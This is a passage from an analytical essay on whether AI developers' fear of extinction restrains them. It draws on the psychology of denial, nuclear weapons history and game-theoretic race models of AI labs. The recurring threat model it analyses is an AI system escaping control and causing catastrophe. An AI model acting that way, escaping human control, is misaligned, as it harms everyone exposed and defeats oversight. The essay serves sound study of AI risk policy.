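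Taken alone, this theory gives the optimists some support. Denial does a worker more harm as the danger grows, so she should see a large risk clearly if she could prevent it. But *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people whose fates depend on one another's choices as well as their own, and in that model a large danger can make denial more likely.

In Bénabou's model, people who work on a joint project receive bad news about it, and each can either take it in or explain it away. Someone who takes it in stops contributing, but she still has to live with the dread of what her colleagues' work will do to her. Let $D$ be the loss she will suffer if the others carry on, $d$ the extra loss that she causes herself by carrying on too, and $s$ the share of a future loss that she feels now, as dread. Leaving out the pleasure of hope, denial suits her roughly when

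$$sD > d$$

If $D$ is 100, $d$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.05, she avoids 5 units of dread and loses 1, so she denies the danger. If her colleagues face the facts and stop, $D$ drops to zero and she has nothing to dread, so she can face the facts too. The same group could therefore settle into either realism or denial. Bénabou calls the second outcome "mutually assured delusion". It arises when other people's overconfidence hurts her and she cannot escape it. When their overconfidence helps her, for example by making them work harder on something still worth doing, their denial makes the news easier to bear and does not spread.

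A test pilot could escape his squadron's bad judgement by resigning. An AI researcher who thinks the technology may kill everyone remains in danger after she resigns, so $D$ is her own death and her family's. The risk she adds personally, $d$, corresponds to the counterfactual risk in the effect condition and may be close to zero. In Bénabou's model, being unable to escape the catastrophe is part of what makes denial attractive, although it is supposed to make developers careful. He found that denial tends to spread downwards in organisations, because employees' fates depend more on their leaders' choices than the other way round.

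### Tests of the two theories

People do avoid learning about their own deaths. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) followed people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. A cheap genetic test predicts the disease perfectly, yet few people without symptoms took it. Untested people were too optimistic about their risk and planned for retirement as if they did not carry the gene, while people who knew they carried it planned very differently. This supports Akerlof and Dickens's assumptions about belief. But the people in the study could do nothing to prevent the disease, so their optimism did them less harm than it would do an engineer who could fix a fault.

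In a more controlled test, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to identify visual patterns, some of which might bring an electric shock. The volunteers were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous, and the danger from AI is at least as ambiguous.

Evidence from factories gives less support to the idea of denial. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, showed chemical workers a warning label and asked them to imagine handling the substance on it. Workers whose label was for asbestos or TNT rated their jobs as more dangerous, wanted more pay and were more likely to say they would leave. But these workers were responding to a new hazard, and Akerlof and Dickens's theory is about hazards people have already grown used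 to.

Bénabou's idea that denial spreads between colleagues is harder to test outside a laboratory, because colleagues also share information and often chose the job for similar reasons. *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs* (Oprea and Yuksel, 2022) reports an experiment in which people exchanged opinions about how well they had done on an intelligence test. The exchange made them more biased, because they gave more weight to flattering opinions. People can therefore reinforce one another's wishful thinking, but the participants were in no danger, so the experiment does not test whether denial spreads because people cannot escape the consequences of others' recklessness.

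### What people charge for risking death

The most direct reply to these arguments is that people want to live, and the pay for dangerous jobs shows how much. Economists compare the pay of similar workers who face different risks of death. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed such studies and found a typical American value of about $7 million per statistical life, in 2000 dollars. At that value, a worker who faced an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year earned about $700 a year more. The value tends to rise with income, so an executive would presumably demand more. The extra pay is also evidence against complete denial, since workers who thought their jobs were safe would not ask for it.

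The figure is an average of quite different estimates, and it may be too low for most people, because the workers who take dangerous jobs are those who mind the danger least. It also comes from very small risks. Applied to a large risk, it would mean that a person would accept a 10 percent chance of death for $700,000, which few people would do, since they couldn't use the money if they died.

Wage premiums are therefore good evidence that most developers would not knowingly risk a substantial chance of death for salary or shares. They are much weaker evidence about developers who hope for longer lives, because the workers in these studies traded risk for money. Bostrom cites a study closer to that case, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The life-years rule implies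 that the old should be the most willing to gamble, but these patients were very reluctant to give up even a little of their remaining time. However, the trade offered them better health, not more years.

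## Nuclear weapons scientists: why fear of the bomb did not stop the work

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb feared that a later war would destroy the cities where their families lived, and the work could not lengthen their own lives. Nearly all of them stayed anyway. At first they thought that if they stopped, only Germany would have the bomb, so their fear gave them a reason to work faster. They also risked their lives in the laboratory, where they became more careful after two deaths.

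### Two deaths from one plutonium core

Plutonium gives off neutrons, which split other plutonium nuclei and release more neutrons. If a lump is big enough, or if material around it reflects enough neutrons back, the reaction sustains itself, which is called criticality. Physicists at Los Alamos measured how close a bomb core was to criticality by moving reflecting material towards the core by hand.

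On August 21, 1945, a week after Japan surrendered, Harry Daghlian was working with a 14-pound core, according to the Linda Hall Library. He dropped a block of tungsten carbide, the core briefly went critical, and he died nearly a month later. Louis Slotin, perhaps the world's leading expert on handling plutonium, had seen what happened to him. Exactly nine months after Daghlian's accident, Slotin showed several colleagues how to bring the same core almost to criticality inside a beryllium shell. The procedure called for spacers to keep the shell's two halves apart. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that he preferred to hold the gap open with a screwdriver instead, and that Enrico Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The Nuclear Museum says the radiation may have contributed to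 the deaths of some of the onlookers years afterwards.

Slotin could have removed most of the danger by leaving the spacers in, which would have been only a small inconvenience. Like some of the test pilots, he may have trusted his own skill. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) attributes the use of hand experiments to the war, because they were quick to change. But Japan had surrendered before either accident, so the physicists were probably keeping up wartime habits they no longer needed.

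After Slotin's death Los Alamos halted its criticality work. A memo proposed remote controls and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law", which means that doubling the distance from a source cuts the dose to a quarter. The laboratory later ran these experiments from a control room about 400 metres away. Compared with a person standing half a metre from the core, and ignoring the extra protection from air and walls, an operator there would receive a dose smaller by a factor of

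$$\left(\frac{400}{0.5}\right)^2 = 640{,}000$$

The precaution made the work slower but did not stop it. With the war over, the laboratory could afford the delay.

### The race with Germany

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, shared that fear. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his later explanation that the bomb's only purpose was to deter Germany from using its own by threatening retaliation. For someone who reasoned this way, stopping the work would increase the danger, so $\Delta p$, the amount by which stopping would lower it, was negative. A physicist with this view would therefore have joined the project even if he cared only about his own safety.

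Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb gradually disappeared. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Groves remark over dinner at Los Alamos that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By then he doubted that Germany could build a bomb in time, but he could not rule out that its scientists had found a shortcut, according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Near the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

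In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. He wrote this forty years later and had a reason to think well of his own decision to leave, but none of the reasons he records for staying was a belief that the bomb was harmless. Hans Bethe told a government hearing in 1954 that the scientists began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

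Rotblat's departure could not influence many colleagues because intelligence officers forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. They had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and they imposed the ban even though they conceded that the file was worthless. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left because the work no longer had the purpose for which he had joined, and he does not say that fear for his own life was a reason.

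### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, a committee advising the US government on atomic policy recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that everyone who understood the subject lived with a vision of Pearl Harbor "repeated in thousandfold magnification, in every one of our major cities".

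They then explained why the United States could not protect itself by staying ahead. Other countries already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own. A larger stockpile would not help either, because a rival who feared being outgunned might attack first. They expected others to catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

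Franck and colleagues proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offering to give it up if other countries did the same. If no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should keep the bomb's success secret to delay the arms race. They also suggested studying how to scatter American industry and city-dwellers so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

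The Franck Report urged restraint in using the bomb but did not ask anyone to stop making bombs. Its argument for delay assumed that the United States would spend the next five or six years building a large stockpile. The government rejected even restraint in use, and an American aircraft bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report was finished.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Designers could make the hydrogen bomb as powerful as they liked by adding cheap fuel. Edward Teller had been considering the weapon since 1942, and after the Soviet test he and others called for a crash programme to build it. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which met in late October under Oppenheimer. All eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort, even though the committee thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon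 within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Some of its reasons were practical. Nobody could prove that a design worked without building and exploding it, and the programme would use up neutrons that could make plutonium for ordinary bombs. Lee DuBridge, one of the members, later worked through the cost. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only

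$$1{,}000^{2/3} = 100$$

times the area. For a realistic target, he thought, about 30 atomic bombs would do as well. Each hydrogen bomb would use material that could make eight atomic bombs, and there would be other costs, so he put the saving at a factor of only two or three.

The members also gave moral reasons. They argued that the weapon could not be confined to military targets, that its radioactivity might have global effects, and that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted a joint pledge with other nations. They thought the United States could check compliance without inspectors because it would probably detect any test. But in the same report, the members asked for more atomic bombs, including battlefield weapons.

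*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Fermi, who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had supported work on it during the war and again from 1947. Nine days before the General Advisory Committee's report against the bomb, Oppenheimer wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. He later said he changed his mind because of James Conant, whom the flash at Trinity had frightened. Glenn Seaborg, a committee member who had signed the Franck Report, was abroad during the meeting, but he had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect and still could not conclude that the country should hold back.

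The commissioners sided with their advisers by three votes to two. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, warned President Truman that about ten Super bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. He added that ships could deliver the bombs, which might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. Commissioner Gordon Dean disagreed, arguing that giving up the weapon would hand the Soviets a monopoly and that a bomb able to obliterate Moscow might deter them from war. Teller thought the American situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

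Both sides were therefore worried about American cities, but they disagreed about whether American restraint would make those cities safer. Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did, and would not otherwise. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, couldn't see how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". On January 31, 1950, Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll taken around that day, 73 percent of Americans supported the bomb and 18 percent did not, though about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. According to The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

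Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb after he and fellow physicist Victor Weisskopf agreed that even winning a war fought with it would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. He worked on it anyway after the Korean War began. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*).

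### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948, before Truman's decision. In his memoirs he recalled that he knew how terrible the weapon was but thought the world would be safer if both sides had it. He also wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1949 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, but he had no reason to flatter Stalin by the time he wrote, so his judgement counts against Oppenheimer's hope.

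Sakharov's doubts grew after a test in November 1955, when the blast killed a soldier and a two-year-old girl. At the banquet afterward, he proposed a toast that their bombs should always explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin answered with a crude joke implying that scientists should build the weapons and let others decide how to use them.

In 1958 Sakharov estimated that radioactive carbon from each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 6,600 people over thousands of years. In 1961 he urged Nikita Khrushchev not to resume testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues, and Sakharov went on to help design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October. By his 1958 estimate, the test would kill about 330,000 people. He thought the bomb might help end testing by showing how dangerous it had become. In 1963 he supported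 the treaty that moved tests underground, and he lost his secret work only after his essay on peace and freedom reached the West in 1968. Harm to strangers, many of them not yet born, troubled him more than danger to himself.

### Did leaders' fear prevent nuclear war?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several have built thousands. A bomb in storage kills nobody, so a government can build one and still choose not to use it. An AI developer may not have that later choice if a system it has trained acts on its own.

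According to the theory of mutual deterrence, leaders hold back because they expect retaliation against their own country and perhaps themselves. Some evidence supports this. In October 1949, American generals discussed whether they would launch an atomic attack if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe, knowing that this could mean bombs on London. Galison and Bernstein report that the generals called it a close question, and that Lilienthal guessed they would not attack. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general, later described a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American strike would kill 80 million of his people. When Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch a missile with a dummy warhead, he trembled and repeatedly asked whether it was really only an exercise.

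But fear of retaliation can't explain every case of restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had none, although the Soviet Union might have responded. Moral revulsion and allies' opinions probably mattered too.

Fear can also push a leader towards attacking. Suppose she thinks there is a chance $q$ that the enemy is about to strike. Let $H$ be the harm if she waits and the enemy does strike, and $h$ the harm she still suffers if she strikes first. A leader who cares only about her own country's losses attacks when

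$$qH > h$$

If $H$ is 100 and $h$ is 60, she attacks once she thinks an enemy strike is more than 60 percent likely. In calm times $q$ is tiny, so her own exposure restrains her. In a crisis or a false alarm, she may think that holding back will not save her. Franck and colleagues foresaw this danger in 1945. Missile submarines reduce it because they survive a first strike and bring $h$ close to $H$.

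On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The men on the submarine would probably have died if they had fired, so their exposure alone did not make them safe. President Kennedy, who was as exposed as anyone, reportedly put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, and he had accepted that risk rather than leave Soviet missiles in Cuba.

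There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test, but like the Titan submersible's 13 safe trips, that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been nearly 4 percent every year, there would still have been a one-in-20 chance of avoiding one.

Fear did not limit the number of weapons either. The United States had about 170 nuclear warheads in 1949 and more than 31,000 in 1967, and the world's total peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted enough weapons to strike back after an attack, so the more their leaders feared the other side's bombs, the more reason they had to build their own.

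## Counterfactual and race reasoning when everyone is at risk

Unlike nuclear powers, which feared their rivals' weapons, AI developers who fear extinction are afraid of the technology itself, whichever company builds it first. Yet a developer with rivals may gain very little safety by stopping.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone if a certain company stays in the race, and a 19 percent chance if it leaves. If the company's head pulls out, she lowers her own risk by one percentage point and gives up all the money, influence and fame she hoped for. A pilot whose aircraft has a 20 percent chance of killing him removes the whole risk by staying on the ground. In the inequality $\Delta p \times L > G$, $\Delta p$ is the counterfactual risk, $L$ is the value people place on their own lives, and $G$ is what they would give up. Since $\Delta p$ is 0.20 for the pilot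 and 0.01 for her, he stays on the ground if he values his life at more than five times what the flight would bring him, while she pulls out only if she values hers at more than a hundred times what she would lose. A sole developer would be in the pilot's position, because cancelling the project would remove all 20 points.

Suppose twenty such companies are racing, and each adds one point of risk. If their heads all value their lives at, say, thirty times what they would lose by stopping, each would be better off if all twenty stopped, but none would stop alone.

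In a race, the hope of a longer life is a weaker reason to keep going, because executives at a company that quits may still benefit from a rival's success. An executive with 25 years left, who would have 50 if AI went well, might expect 40 years if her company stays in the race (80 percent of 50) and 40.5 if it quits. Medical progress therefore gives her no reason to stay, and she stays only if the money and fame are worth more to her than half a year of life. A sole developer could remove the danger more easily by quitting, but its executives would also give up the longer life.

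Individual employees have even less influence. If Anyone Builds It describes a researcher who thinks that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without her, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed, so she may as well take a salary of six or seven figures. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI after years of warning about the technology, said in June 2025 that AI development was happening whether he took part or not, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." Yudkowsky and Soares think such reasoning explains only part of what developers do, and suspect that many developers have never really imagined the deaths they talk about.

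### Why teams that would all die still cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would sacrifice to finish first. Each of $n$ teams has a level of skill $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. When $e$ is 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

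Every team loses everything in a disaster and knows exactly how its precautions affect the odds, so the conditions of incidence and belief are both fully met. Complete safety would be best for every team if none cared who won, but any enmity between them gives each a reason to cut corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Taking a win from a rival is worth $se$ to it, since the rival's AI would have worked with probability $s$. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous on the $1/n$ of occasions when it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

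$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with $s$ never above 1. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case $\mu = 1$, in which dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole gap in skill between the best and worst possible team.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's skill | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if all know everyone's |
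|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually does too, for much the same reason that quitting removes so little risk in the twenty-company example. A team's precautions protect it only when it wins, and with five teams it expects to win one race in five. But adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

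In this model, it is always safest if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety precautions could decide the race. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it is safer for all the teams to know one another's skill than for each to know only its own.

The percentages depend on invented values. Nobody has measured $e$ for real executives, and few would call a competitor's success as bad as everyone's death. The teams in the model also choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. The model still shows that equal and complete exposure isn't enough to make competitors safe.

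Making it less painful to lose should also help, because in the model this has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the model to firms that agree in advance to share the winner's profits. In theory, such an agreement can bring complete safety and leave every firm better off if they sign it before a clear leader emerges. The firms gain most from it when the race is most dangerous.

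### Races in which rivals can react

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational because a firm that drops out loses its chance of the prize but is still exposed to the danger its rivals create.

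Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to race. Two countries compete, and the first to deploy a superhuman AI takes a prize worth $V$. Deploying costs $I$. The AI is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise both countries suffer ruin $D$. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are

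$$\text{first} = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{second} = -(1-\pi)D$$

The ruin term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares them, and the country prefers to go first whenever $V > I/\pi$. If $I$ is 1, $\pi$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 100, a country rushes to deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25, although it would need a prize of 26.25 to break even after counting its own expected ruin. Raising $D$ to 1,000 raises the break-even prize to about 251, but the country still rushes once the prize exceeds 1.25. Tan calls the gap between the rush threshold and the break-even prize the "suicide region".

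Rohin Shah thought the comparison with nuclear deterrence made AI look worse than it is, but Tan concludes the opposite. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason a country has not to strike, because it normally survives if it holds back. But a country that holds back from AI still suffers whatever disaster its rival causes.

But the ruin cancels only because Tan assumes that when one country waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, which is the same as setting $\Delta p$ to zero. If waiting sometimes meant that nobody deployed, $D$ would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that the real race is already under way. That may be right, but it is a judgement about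 American and Chinese intentions that can't be derived from the algebra.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, a question that became topical when the head of Anthropic called for slower development that September. Safety research advances at a steady rate $g$, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability advances and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's does. Let $\lambda$ be the disaster rate that racing brings, averaged in a suitable way. There are three possibilities:

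| Danger from racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$ | Keeping pace; racing at all times is no longer stable |

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would earn more by keeping pace together, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival never does. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader who slows until such a rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5 percent less than one who races throughout.

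In this model, unlike in Tan's, greater danger eventually restrains the firms, because each can see the other slow down and respond. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of disaster, but they note that firms that also cared about wider losses would find it easier to keep pace. An executive's fear for her own life should have the same effect.

Visible progress helps when firms interact repeatedly, whereas it was dangerous in the 2013 model, where teams chose only once and knowing that a rival was close could only tempt them to take more risk. Firms that interact repeatedly can promise to slow down for as long as the other does and to race if it cheats, but that threat works only if they notice cheating quickly. Some progress is hard to see because companies often have internal systems more advanced than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels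 of danger, restraint collapses if progress stays hidden for longer than a certain time, because a cheater can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would reveal progress sooner. Tan warns that openness could still backfire near the end of the race, when a firm that sees its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

### The careful developer

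Some developers claim not just that quitting would achieve little, but that their participation lowers the danger, because a careful company may take the place of a careless one. If they are right, $\Delta p$ is negative, and fear of extinction is a reason to join.

The claim can be true. Suppose existing companies would cause a disaster with probability 20 percent, and a newcomer that would do so with probability 10 percent has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Its entry changes the total risk to

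$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 17.5\%$$

which saves everyone, including its founders, 2.5 points. But that leaves out how the others react. If they hurry in response and their risk rises to 24 percent, the total becomes 20.5 percent, and the careful newcomer has made things worse. It breaks even if their risk rises to about 23.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply a much larger reaction. With ignorant teams, maximum enmity and $\mu = 1$, a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent because the first two cut their precautions. That newcomer is no more careful than the others, though, so the comparison is not quite fair to the claim.

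Several companies can also believe the claim at once. Four companies might each put their own risk at 10 percent and everyone else's at 20. Each would think it was reducing the total risk to 17.5 percent, but if all four were actually at 20, the total would still be 20. Tan reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and that Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and xAI might both be more careful than OpenAI, but they also compete with each other. People who overrate their own care are more likely to start companies, so a founder's confidence is weak evidence that the company will be careful. Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and the one who acts is often the one who has misjudged most.

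Tan adds a term for this belief to his model. If $\pi_{\text{self}}$ is the chance that a developer thinks its own system would be safe, its extra reason to go first is

$$D\,(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

With $D$ at 100 and chances of catastrophe of 90 and 80 percent, the extra reason to deploy is worth 10, ten times the cost of deploying in the earlier example. The developer would deploy even if its system earned nothing, and greater fear of the catastrophe would make it race faster. This also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Physicists on the Manhattan Project were wrong about their rival, since Germany was not close to a bomb.

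The argument's history is another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI researchers now often say China would otherwise build advanced AI first. They spoke to many of OpenAI's founders before the company started, and they say the founders did not make this argument at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares are guessing at motives, and a justification can be sound even if someone thought of it late. But a developer who really believed the argument would want to know how careful its rivals were and whether they would agree to stop.

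### What a public exit might change

The one-point estimate assumes everyone else carries on when a company leaves. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes this. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced its product might end the human race and closed, governments would have trouble ignoring it. Several AI companies have said they might slow down if their rivals did, and one closure would show them that at least one rival meant it.

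Suppose a closure made a binding agreement 10 percentage points more likely, and the agreement would cut the remaining risk from 19 percent to 4. The closure would then remove

$$1 + 0.10 \times 15 = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

rather than one. If the company had been the most careful of the group, its departure might raise the others' risk and cancel some of this. It would also do no more safety research. The essay replies that much of that research needs no new frontier system, and that the company could spend its remaining money on safety and coordination until it ran out.

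One commenter thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could have such an effect, and that people would see any other company's closure as an excuse for losing money. The closed company's staff and ideas could also move to rivals. The essay concedes that one closure probably wouldn't solve the problem, and its author later put the chance of any company closing at close to zero. There is no case to check the 10-point guess against. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is a poor test because he had to keep his reasons secret.

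### When shared danger makes agreement easier

In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off armed whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither were armed. This prisoner's dilemma gives both sides a permanent reason to cheat on a treaty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a large enough shared danger removes that reason.

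Let $W$ be what a country gains by building a superintelligence that it controls, and suppose the other country loses as much. Let $D$ be each country's loss if the system escapes control, and $p$ the chance that it does. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the possible gain and loss of $W$ cancel, leaving each with an expected payoff of $-pD$. The table sets $W$ at 1 and $D$ at 9.

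| What happens | Country A's expected payoff, $p$ = 5% | Country A's expected payoff, $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Only B builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5 percent, A does better by building whatever B does. At 20 percent, A prefers to pause if B pauses, and wants to build only if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. The change comes when

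$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

which is 50 percent if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times worse, and 1 percent if it is 99 times worse. Above that level, neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

The essay is partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that any treaty would be extremely unstable because a country could so easily break out of it and win. He may still be right below the threshold. Above it, a country would break out only from fear that the other was about to. How much trust it needs follows from the same payoffs. A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is greater than

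$$\frac{(1-p)\,W}{p\,D}$$

This is 44 percent at a 20 percent risk, but about 90 percent at an 11 percent risk. Just above the threshold, a little suspicion would be enough to restart the race. The essay therefore argues that verification is the hard part.

Both sides must also believe that the danger exceeds the threshold. A government that put it at 5 percent would still want to cheat, however frightened its partner was. Agreements are also harder to keep with more parties. If ten developers could each stop the agreement from working, and each was 95 percent likely to comply, the chance that all ten would comply is only about 60 percent. It may be easiest to agree early, while nobody knows who will win. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that all states, including the current leaders, would then prefer joint restraint to a race, but would still race unless they coordinated.

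Self-interest can also raise the threshold. One commenter pointed out that building a superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. For someone who would double her remaining years, the threshold is 50 percent, as under the life-years rule. The author replied that government officials mostly don't think this way but that the heads of AI companies might. If so, governments could keep to an agreement at a level of risk that the executives bound by it would still be tempted to take.

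The essay also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so a country whose rival is building one adds no danger by building its own. This assumption makes agreement harder, and it may be false. If a second system could also escape control, building it would add to the danger. Two developers who each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster would together create a 19 percent risk, and either could reduce it by nine percentage points by stopping alone. The author agreed in a reply to a comment that, over the upper range of risks, pausing would then be the only stable outcome.

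## Bankers and personal liability: exposure measured against comparison groups

In the race models, each firm knows what it stands to lose and acts accordingly. Real people may not, and the histories of pilots and laboratory workers mostly lack a comparison group. Banking has one, because legal changes altered how much bankers could lose when a bank failed but left their work much the same.

### Double liability

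A bank mostly lends out its depositors' money. Shareholders keep the profit when risky loans pay off, but if the loans go badly wrong, they lose only what they put in and depositors lose the rest. From 1817 most American banks operated under double liability, a rule that made shareholders bear more of the losses. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had paid in $100 could owe up to $100 more to depositors and other creditors. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said the rule would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations." In some states, a shareholder who sold their shares remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay.

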